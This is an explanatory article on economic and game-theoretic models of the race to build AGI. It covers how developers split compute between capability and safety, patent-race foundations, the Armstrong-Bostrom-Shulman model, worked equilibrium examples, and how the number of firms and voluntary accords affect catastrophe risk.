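# How market structure, resources and institutions shape the balance between speed and safety in AGI development

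## How developers divide resources between speed and safety, and why economists model it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does a wide range of cognitive work at or above human level. A handful of companies are trying to build it. Each has limited chips, money and researchers to divide between capability work, which brings AGI sooner, and safety work, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. Economists have recently used formal models to try to explain what makes a developer put more into speed and less into safety. Many of these models derive from models of patent races.

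The division is easiest to see in computing power, or compute, the industry's main input. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists three uses for it: serving customers, making models more capable through research, and researching how to make them less likely to do harm. All three run on the same chips, so their shares sum to one. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a laboratory at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the remaining 45 percent into serving customers. Its speed share, the fraction of resources that goes to advancing capability, is therefore 0.5.

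A developer can increase safety without losing speed by moving compute from customers to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines this option in a scenario where full speed carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Moving compute this way, with the largest transfers early, lowers the probability to 51 percent without delaying any capability milestone. Customers get less service, which matters to a company that has to pay for its next data centre. Simpler race models leave out customers and divide resources only between speed and safety, so each unit added to one is taken from the other.

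Calling the stock fixed is also a simplification. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's reading of the company's filing to sell shares, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 5,300 staff in September 2026 and about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. It has also signed cloud contracts worth around $450 billion over seven to ten years. So the stock does grow, but over years, and more money does not give a developer more time to test a model that is nearly finished. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic conceded in the same filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

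### Competition, resources and institutions

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue that market structure, resource constraints and institutions shape how developers divide resources between speed and safety. There is a recent example of each factor.

Market structure means how many developers compete and on what terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, would have preferred that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange, in which neither offered to slow down alone. Anthropic's position had not changed by the autumn, judging by its filing, which thezvi reads as a refusal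 to slow down unless the whole industry does.

Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. Meanwhile, the price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on a one-year contract had risen 60 percent in a year. The dispute did not involve safety research, but if a company as rich as Google has to take compute from one team to supply another, other projects would obviously have a use for a safety team's compute.

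Institutions are the rules and commitments that bind developers. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three. The accord is voluntary, and Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. The US government had intervened more directly three months earlier, when it told OpenAI to hold back the public release of its model GPT-5.6 and approved early customers one by one, as Hashim reported in *GPT-5.6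 gets the Fable treatment*. Even that order did not limit the pace of research on the next model.

### The concepts, in one small example

Suppose two equal developers are racing, and each can be careful or fast. The *prize*, which is what the winner gains over the loser, is worth 10. A catastrophe would cost each of them 20, whichever of them built the system that caused it. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives, is 10 percent. Each developer that goes fast adds 5 percentage points to that risk. A fast developer facing a careful one wins three times in four. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to work out what each developer can expect:

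| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | −0.5 |
| Developer is fast | 4.5 | 1 |

The top left entry, for instance, is half the prize (5) minus a tenth of the catastrophe (2).

Each developer gets 1.5 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and end up with 1 each, though both would have had 3 if they had been careful. Both going fast is the *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing only its own, even if everyone would be better off with a different set.

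This happens because each developer counts only its own loss. Going fast adds 5 points of risk, which means a loss of 1 for the developer and 1 for its rival. The rival's loss is an *external cost*, the part of the risk a developer creates that falls on others and that the developer does not count. With three equal developers, as in Gan's scenario, each counts a third of the harm that its speed does to the group. The table leaves out people outside the industry, who would bear most of the loss in a real catastrophe.

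Economists compare such outcomes with the choice of a *planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs everyone's gains and losses. A planner who cared only about these two developers would choose care for both, because one of them wins the prize in any case and speed only adds risk. A planner for society as a whole would also count outsiders' losses and the benefits people forgo while AGI is delayed, so its choice is less obvious. How to read a paper's results therefore depends on which planner it uses. Gan's benchmark, for example, maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff and leaves out consumers' gains and any losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes.

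The *hazard* is the rate per month or year at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which Gan converts to a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent (1 − e^−0.12). Slower development can reduce the hazard in each month but prolong the period of danger, so whether delay lowers the cumulative hazard depends on how much safer each step becomes while the developer waits.

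### From patent races to a disaster that everyone shares

The machinery is older than the worry about AI. In the patent-race model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, *n* identical firms each make one investment *x* in research. The investment buys a rate of discovery *h(x)*, so that a bigger outlay makes an early success more likely without guaranteeing it. The firm that gets there first takes the whole prize. Firm *i* wins with probability

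*h(xᵢ) / [h(x₁) + … + h(xₙ)]*,

its share of the industry's total research rate, and the expected wait for the first discovery is one divided by that total.

When more firms compete in this model, each spends less, because the same spending now gives it a smaller chance of winning. But the combined rate of discovery still rises, so the discovery comes earlier. If two laboratories each have a discovery rate of 0.10 a year, the expected wait is five years; with four laboratories at 0.07 each, it is about three and a half. Loury also found that too many firms enter and that each spends more than would be best for the group, even if a discovery is worth the same to the winner as to society. Each firm overspends because part of the effect of its spending is to reduce its rivals' chances.

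Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) reached a similar view of speed in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*. They argued that competition in research raises innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, and that the market can produce research that is too fast. They also argued that the market may take too little risk. Unlike the risk discussed in the AI literature, the risk in their paper is the uncertainty of a research project, whose failure mostly harms the firm that chose it.

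In both of these models, a firm that loses the race loses only what it spent. Excess speed wastes money but brings the invention sooner, so a government might reasonably tolerate a good deal of it. Later patent-race models let firms watch each other's progress and respond, but a losing firm still lost only what it had spent. The AI models drop this assumption. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added the choice between speed and safety to a race model in 2016, and in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster permanently cuts every firm's profits to zero, no matter how far behind the firm was.

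This undermines the usual case for competition, which relies on careless firms bearing the losses from their own mistakes. An airline that skimps on maintenance loses passengers to one that does not. If an accident at either airline would destroy both, the careful one gains no such advantage, and its caution protects its rival as much as itself. More competitors may still bring lower prices and earlier products, but they also mean more firms that each take into account only a small part of the danger.

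Company documents already describe a shared harm that is far milder than extinction but creates the same kind of incentive. Anthropic told prospective investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could expose it to public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models had not caused the incident, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

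Standard investment theory has firms delay when a mistake is costly and hard to undo, which is roughly right when the loss is private. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this does not carry over to a shared loss, so even a very large potential catastrophe may not stop the race by itself. Suppose a rival is going to deploy AGI anyway, with probability *p* of a catastrophe that causes a loss of *D* for everyone. Winning the race is then worth the prize minus *pD*, and losing it is worth minus *pD*. The difference is the prize, so the size of *D* does not affect the incentive to win. Wioletta Dziuda gives the same reasoning in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that the catastrophe hits firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

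The cancellation depends on *p* being the same whatever the developer does. In the small example above, *p* changes because each fast developer adds 5 percentage points to it. If the loss from a catastrophe rises from 20 to 60, going fast adds 2.5 to a developer's expected prize but 3 to its expected loss, so both developers are careful without a rule requiring it. The break-even loss is 50. Below that, the developers race, although a planner who cares only about the two of them would prefer care at any loss above zero.

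*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a comparable result with a much richer model. Two firms can speed up, pause and resume as they watch each other, and the danger grows with the leader's distance ahead of a slowly advancing safety threshold. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting mutual restraint is not. In a middle range, either can happen. When the hazard is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. The size of the danger therefore affects whether developers race, provided that a developer's own restraint changes the odds of catastrophe. This is plausible when two firms can see and respond to each other's moves, but the bleaker argument is probably more accurate when there are many close rivals who will press on regardless.

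Competition can also delay deployment. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy a risky AI system and find two distortions. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, which is more likely the more similar their technologies are. Firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments for free, in which case too few enter. Which distortion dominates depends on how much a firm loses by entering late.

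### Who builds these models

Most of these models come from academic economists and political scientists. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work at the University of Chicago's public policy school and Polborn at Vanderbilt. Drew Fudenberg, at MIT, helped to write the patent-race literature in the 1980s. Policy institutes also build models, including one published by RAND in which competing states choose whether to accelerate. Some economists who work on AI have moved to the developers. Hashim reported in June 2026 that Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left academia for jobs at the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. The race papers cite Jones's work on trading growth against existential risk. Working for a developer doesn't make an economist's theorems less valid, but it may leave the economist less free to choose which assumptions to explore.

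These researchers mostly produce theorems and simulations. A theorem shows that if developers' payoffs and choices take a certain form, a certain pattern of racing follows. It holds for all numbers that fit its assumptions, and it usually gives the direction of an effect, such as more firms leading to more speed, but not its size. Simulations estimate the size, but their results depend on the numbers put in. Gan took the 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which had chosen it by judgment. Gan also assumed the 50 percent research share, and set the strength of the competition for the prize at whatever value would make three racing laboratories choose that share.

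## Setting up a race model and solving it

Before solving a race model, the modeler has to decide who plays, what the players divide, how speed turns into a chance of winning, how safety lowers the risk, who suffers a catastrophe, and whether the players choose once or over time. Each choice tends to push the answer in a particular direction, sometimes more than the parameter values chosen later do.

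### The modeller's choices

The players are usually companies or states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries and assumes that governments guide what their companies do. A state may fear a rival's victory more than a company does, because it could lose its independence and not just a market. Models of states therefore tend to assume a wide gap between winning and losing, which favours speed. They also treat a whole country as one decision-maker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two superpowers this way, and its authors acknowledge that this leaves out elections and a ruling party's short-term decisions to stay in power.

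Limiting the model to two players keeps the algebra short, but the model then can't show how the number of developers affects speed. If the two players are also identical, the model will usually miss outcomes in which a leader is careful while a laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues find when one state is ahead.

The choices a model gives its players determine which remedies it can be used to evaluate. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms can move resources from speed to safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose only their speed. Safety advances at a fixed rate that no firm can change, so a firm can become safer only by waiting. Such a model can show when a pause works, but not whether more money for safety research would help.

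Some models give players only two options. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states either pause, which carries no risk, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win. With so few options, a small change in the payoffs can flip a player from racing to pausing, while on a continuous scale the same change would usually shift its speed only slightly. Roussel and colleagues think governments do choose in coarse steps, but they accept that including a third option, continuing development with more attention to safety, would be more realistic.

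The rule that picks the winner sets the reward for cutting corners. Under the simplest rule, the developer with the highest score wins for certain. Loury's patent race works like a lottery in which each firm's chance is its share of the total research rate. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use a formula that can come close to either certainty or a coin toss. State *i* beats state *j* with probability

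*e^(m·kᵢ) / [e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)]*,

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 88 percent if *m* is 10. The more decisive the race, the more a small cut in safety buys, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. The lottery has a different bias: a firm that spends nothing on speed has no chance of winning, so stopping alone means giving up the prize.

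The modeller next specifies how safety affects risk. In many models only the winner's safety counts, so a careless developer does no harm if it loses. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser affect the risk too, the race became more dangerous as the loser's effect grew, because each state could rely on the other's precautions and take fewer of its own. Many models also assume that a developer at the highest safety level runs no risk. This makes restraint look attractive because it presumes that enough effort solves the technical problem.

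A pause is also worth more in some models than in others. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that only active development is dangerous, so the danger ends once every firm stops. In their later paper, systems already ahead of the safety threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up.

A catastrophe may hurt everyone or only the developer that caused it. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the unsafe developer loses its own gains in a disaster. Similarly, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that fails a safety draw at the end of the race loses everything it earned, while its rival keeps its earnings. A private loss does no harm to others, and it deters carelessness more than a shared loss does. A shared loss need not mean extinction. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack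 (2021) point out that all firms would also lose everything if an accident led to a complete ban on the technology.

Finally, the players may choose once or many times. In a one-off game, nobody can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up, so these models tend to predict racing. They also leave out what a developer might learn by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* makes such learning central to its model of when states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. Gan's model falls between the two types, because the danger builds up over time but each laboratory keeps the same research share throughout. In continuous-time models, developers can adjust their choices during the race.

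### The first model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the first formal model of the race to build a dangerous AI. *Racing to the Precipice* appeared first as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and then in a journal in 2016. Others have since extended the model. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, and Bova and colleagues added a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits.

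The model has *n* developers. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A developer's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − *s*.

The maximum *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A developer can gain at most one point by dropping all precautions. Differences in capability usually outweigh that point if *µ* is 5, but skimping on safety can decide the race if *µ* is 0.2.

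A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a catastrophe, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for *enmity*. If *e* is 0, the developer does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a catastrophe. An enmity of 0.4 means that, compared with winning safely, losing to a rival that wins safely is 40 percent as bad as a catastrophe.

Armstrong and colleagues solve this game under three assumptions about what the developers know.

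In the first case, no developer knows any capability, including its own. All developers choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *se*, so the higher chance of winning raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/*µ*. The extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. These two effects are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

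In the second case, each developer knows only its own capability. The equilibrium safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker developers take greater risks than stronger ones.

In the third case everyone knows everything, and the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, *s*, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The two are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, where the runner-up gives up, and the leader picks that level. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk of catastrophe is 70 percent. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6.

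In all three cases the safety level cannot exceed 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of catastrophe:

| What developers know | Safety level of the winner | Overall risk when *µ* is small |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*), for *µ* < *en* |
| Their own capability | *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *nµ*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)], for *µ* < *en* − *e* + 1 |
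| All capabilities | Δ/*e* | 1 − *µ*/[*e*(*n* + 1)], for *µ* < *e* |

For larger values of *µ* the risk is lower and the formulas for the second and third cases are longer. The following percentages come from putting sample numbers into the full set:

| Developers (*n*) | Capability (*µ*) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk, no capabilities known | Risk, own known | Risk, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
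| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 89% | 67% |

Greater enmity between developers makes the race more dangerous whatever they know, and so does a technology for which risk-taking matters more than skill. Adding developers usually increases the danger too. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each developer knows only its own. In the fifth and sixth rows, which show this case, going from two developers to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1 percent. Only weak developers take large risks here, and the winner among five is unlikely to be weak.

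The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The race is safest when no developer knows any capability, including its own, and often most dangerous when everyone knows them all, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. The last row, where capability and enmity are both low, is an exception. There, a developer that knows only its own capability takes almost no precautions, whereas one that can see its lead may find it large enough to allow some.

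These results depend heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the effect of information when luck plays a larger part. The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) offers its results as a guide to safer development only if they persist in more realistic models.

### A worked example

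In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a catastrophe has a payoff of 0 and no outcome has a lower one, so the value of winning can never be negative. Negative payoffs are needed to study whether developers might race for something they would be better off without. The following example, invented for illustration, includes them and is simple enough to solve by hand.

An industry's *n* equal firms share one unit of resources, so each has *R* = 1/*n*. A firm spends *s* on speed and the rest, *x* = *R* − *s*, on safety. (In the previous model, *s* stood for safety.) Spending on speed sets the rate at which a firm may reach AGI, so firm *i* wins with probability *sᵢ*/*S*, where *S* is the firms' total spending on speed. The winner's AGI is catastrophic with probability *d* = 1 − *x*. If the AGI is safe, the winner's payoff is 1 and every other firm's is 0. If it is catastrophic, every firm's payoff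 is −0.5. Payoffs are not discounted, so a prize in ten years is worth as much as one today.

If firm *i* wins, it can expect (1 − *dᵢ*) − 0.5*dᵢ*, or 1 − 1.5*dᵢ*. This is its *value of winning*. If firm *j* wins instead, firm *i* can expect −0.5*dⱼ*. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives firm *i*'s payoff:

*[sᵢ(1 − 1.5dᵢ) − 0.5·Σ(j≠i) sⱼdⱼ] / S*

To find the equilibrium, suppose that all firms spend the same amount on speed, then check whether one of them would gain by moving a little more from safety to speed.

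1. Each extra unit of speed raises the firm's chance of winning by (1 − 1/*n*)/*S*. Winning instead of losing is worth (1 − 1.5*d*) − (−0.5*d*) = 1 − *d*. The gain is therefore (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *d*)/*S*.
2. Each unit that leaves safety raises *d* by one unit. If the firm wins, that costs it 1.5, made up of the lost prize of 1 and the damage of 0.5. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is 1.5/*n*.
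3. In equilibrium, gain and cost are equal. Since *S* = *ns*, this simplifies to (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − *d*) = 1.5*s*.
4. The probability of a safe outcome, 1 − *d*, is just the spending on safety, 1/*n* − *s*. Writing *a* for the speed share, *s*/*R* = *ns*, and multiplying both sides by *n*² gives (*n* − 1)(1 − *a*) = 1.5*na*.
5. Solving for *a* gives the equilibrium speed share:

*a = (n − 1) / (2.5n − 1)*

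With two firms, the speed share is 25 percent. Each firm has 0.5 units of resources and spends 0.125 on speed and 0.375 on safety. The probability of catastrophe is 0.625. Winning is worth 1 − 1.5 × 0.625 = 0.0625, and losing is worth −0.5 × 0.625 = −0.3125. Each firm is equally likely to win or lose, so its expected payoff is −0.125.

Neither firm gains by moving alone. When one stays at 25 percent, the other's payoff falls to about −0.129 at 20 percent and about −0.128 at 30 percent.

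The damage of 0.5 cancels out in step 1 but not in step 2, so greater damage slows the race. If a catastrophe does damage *L* instead of 0.5, the speed share is (*n* − 1)/[(2 + *L*)*n* − 1]. Raising *L* from 0.5 to 5 cuts the two-firm share from 25 percent to about 8 percent, but no finite *L* brings it to zero.

Both firms would be better off if both slowed down. At a speed share of 10 percent each, the risk is 55 percent and each firm's payoff is −0.05. The payoff keeps improving as they slow down further because the model leaves out discounting, so delay doesn't reduce their payoffs. The risk never falls below 50 percent because neither firm has enough resources for full safety. A model for policy would need to include a penalty for delay and some evidence on how much safety a given budget buys.

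### Common errors

The value of winning differs from the payoff from racing. In the two-firm example, the value of winning is positive, so each firm would rather win than see nobody reach AGI. The payoff from racing is negative, so each firm would be better off if there were no race. Even if the value of winning were negative, a firm would not quit as long as losing to an equally dangerous rival was worse.

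Comparisons between papers can also mislead when the papers use different scales. Armstrong and colleagues set a catastrophe at 0 and a safe win at 1. On that scale, a winner's advantage of *W* and a catastrophe cost of *C* in Roussel and colleagues' model amount to an enmity of *W*/(1 + *C*). For example, a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with a catastrophe cost of 9 has an enmity of 0.1. The older model therefore already covers catastrophes that cost more than a safe win is worth, although Roussel and colleagues present them as a departure from it. The newer model's additional outcomes probably result more from its restriction to two options than from the cost of a catastrophe.

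A modeller has to derive a race's payoffs to know whether it is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each developer gains by racing although both would prefer restraint. The most common error is to assume that it is one, like the careful-or-fast game in the previous section. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing in this form. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

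*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, sets up and solves a race model with very few assumptions. It replies to Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any agreement to hold back would be unstable because breaking out is too easy. Ash thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent.

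In the essay's model, two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it keeps control of its AI with probability 1 − *p*, gaining *W* while the other side loses *W*. With probability *p* it loses control and both sides lose *D*. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses of *W* average out and each side's expected payoff is −*pD*.

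Building while the other side holds back is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. This is better than the 0 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). Suppose winning is worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −90, which puts the cut-off at 10 percent. If *p* is 5 percent, building alone is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *p* is 20 percent, building alone is worth 8 − 18 = −10, so each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

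The essay is right that a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, but it is less reassuring about the prospects for restraint. If the other side is building, building too is better at any *p* below 1, because it turns a certain defeat into an even chance of victory. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium, and each side needs to be confident that the other has really stopped. The essay accepts that verification is the hard part, and Ash's worry is a secret project. The model also leaves out the downsides of holding back, such as delayed medical advances. One commenter noted that a leader who hopes AI will extend their own life has more to gain from building it, which would raise *W* and therefore the cut-off.

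The RAND report models a different decision, although it seems to take the opposite side. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, so nobody can choose a world without it, and ask only whether each country accelerates. Even so, they find that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived costs of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first.

Several other models also find that the type of game changes with the danger. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms race whatever their rivals do when the risk is low relative to profits. When it is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other stops. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma because they assume that states put survival first. Roussel and colleagues' formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, using the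 lower of their two settings for technological uncertainty. Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, mutual racing and a mutual pause are both equilibria. Above 8.9 times, both states pause.

A race is a prisoner's dilemma only if each player is tempted to race and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. This is a *deadlock*, in which both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome only when the maximum risk a player can accumulate over the race exceeds about 13 percent.

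Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and that of racing alone from 4 to 3 because victory may not bring lasting dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in their revised table it is still never worse than holding back. Both choices earn 3 against a rival that holds back, and racing earns 1 rather than 0 against a rival that races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that one country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

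A small change turns the worked example into three of these games. Suppose that the two firms can choose only between speed shares of 10 and 25 percent:

| | Rival at 10% | Rival at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm at 10% | −0.050 | −0.173 |
| Firm at 25% | −0.034 | −0.125 |

With a catastrophe loss of 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.8 and 2.75, it is a stag hunt. Above 2.75, each firm chooses a speed share of 10 percent whatever its rival does. If the firms can choose any speed share, these thresholds disappear. Each loss then has one symmetric equilibrium, and the equilibrium speed share falls smoothly from 22 percent at a loss of 0.8 to 12 percent at 2.75.

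## The number of competing developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn began work on *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by asking whether there should be one firm or many, and only later turned to other policies, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work. They concluded that a race with more firms is both faster and more dangerous.

### Fragmentation and the industry pool

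Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms believe that reaching AGI first is enormously valuable, although an AGI built with too little safety work may cause a catastrophe that hits all of them. The researchers study *fragmentation*, the division of an industry among more developers, while holding constant the *industry pool*, the total resources of all developers. In their model, fragmentation shifts part of the pool from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the conditional risk is higher.

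The National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper in May 2026, restricts access to the full text, and the public abstract gives the results without equations. The worked example in the previous section is a separate and much simpler model, but it produces the same pattern. In that example, *n* equal firms share one unit of resources and a catastrophe costs each of them 0.5. The equilibrium speed share of (*n* − 1)/(2.5*n* − 1) gives these results:

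| Firms | Speed share | Safety spending per firm | Conditional risk | Value of winning | Value if a rival wins | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.375 | 62.5% | 0.063 | −0.313 | −0.125 |
| 3 | 30.8% | 0.231 | 76.9% | −0.154 | −0.385 | −0.308 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.167 | 83.3% | −0.250 | −0.417 | −0.375 |
| 5 | 34.8% | 0.130 | 87.0% | −0.304 | −0.435 | −0.409 |

As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, for two reasons. First, moving resources from safety to speed makes a firm's AGI more dangerous, but this hurts the firm only if its AGI arrives first, which happens half the time with two firms and a fifth of the time with five. Second, a firm with more rivals has more to gain from speed, because its rivals together hold a larger share of the total chance of winning.

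The share spent on speed levels off and never passes 40 percent. As safety budgets shrink, the winner is less likely to benefit from winning, so developers have less reason to race.

Each firm spends less on speed when there are more firms, while the industry as a whole spends more, as in Loury's patent race. Going from two firms to five cuts each firm's spending on speed by 44 percent and its spending on safety, which Loury's model does not include, by 65 percent.

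### The critical market size

The value of winning is slightly positive with two firms but negative with three, so with three even the winner can expect to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a *critical market size* in their own model, the number of developers above which firms still race even though the value of winning is negative. Above this number, extra resources per firm also raise the conditional risk instead of lowering it.

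In the worked example, the critical size is between two and three firms. The value of winning is 1 − 1.5*d*, where *d* is the conditional risk, so it is zero when *d* is two-thirds. Since *d* is one minus the winner's safety spending, each firm then spends a third of a unit on safety. Equilibrium safety spending per firm is 1.5/(2.5*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of firms, and this equals a third when *n* is 2.2.

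The critical size depends heavily on the assumed loss from a catastrophe. It is 2.2 firms if the loss is 0.5, and about 6.2 if the loss is 0.1. If the loss is 1, it falls to about 1.7, so even two firms race for something with a negative value. Doubling the industry pool while keeping the loss at 0.5 raises the critical size from 2.2 to 4. The critical size of a real industry depends on these quantities, which nobody has measured.

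When there are more firms than the critical number, they race because losing is worse than winning. With three firms, winning is worth −0.154 and losing −0.385. If one firm stops racing while its rivals carry on as before, its payoff falls from −0.308 to −0.385, because it is still exposed to whatever the others build. If the other two adjust to having one fewer rival, the firm that quit gets −0.375, which is still worse than racing. All three would get 0 if none ever built AGI, but no firm can ensure that alone.

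Tan (2025) reaches a similar result in *The Suicide Region* with a model of investment options, and concludes that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin.

The argument assumes that a firm that quits is as exposed to a catastrophe as one that stays, which is reasonable for extinction. But quitting would give some protection against a smaller disaster, such as an accident that leads to lawsuits against the firm responsible and new rules for everyone else, so firms might leave the race once the value of winning turned negative.

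### Executives who warn about the race and keep racing

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow capability work so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back tools for pacing development. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported OpenAI's appeal in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

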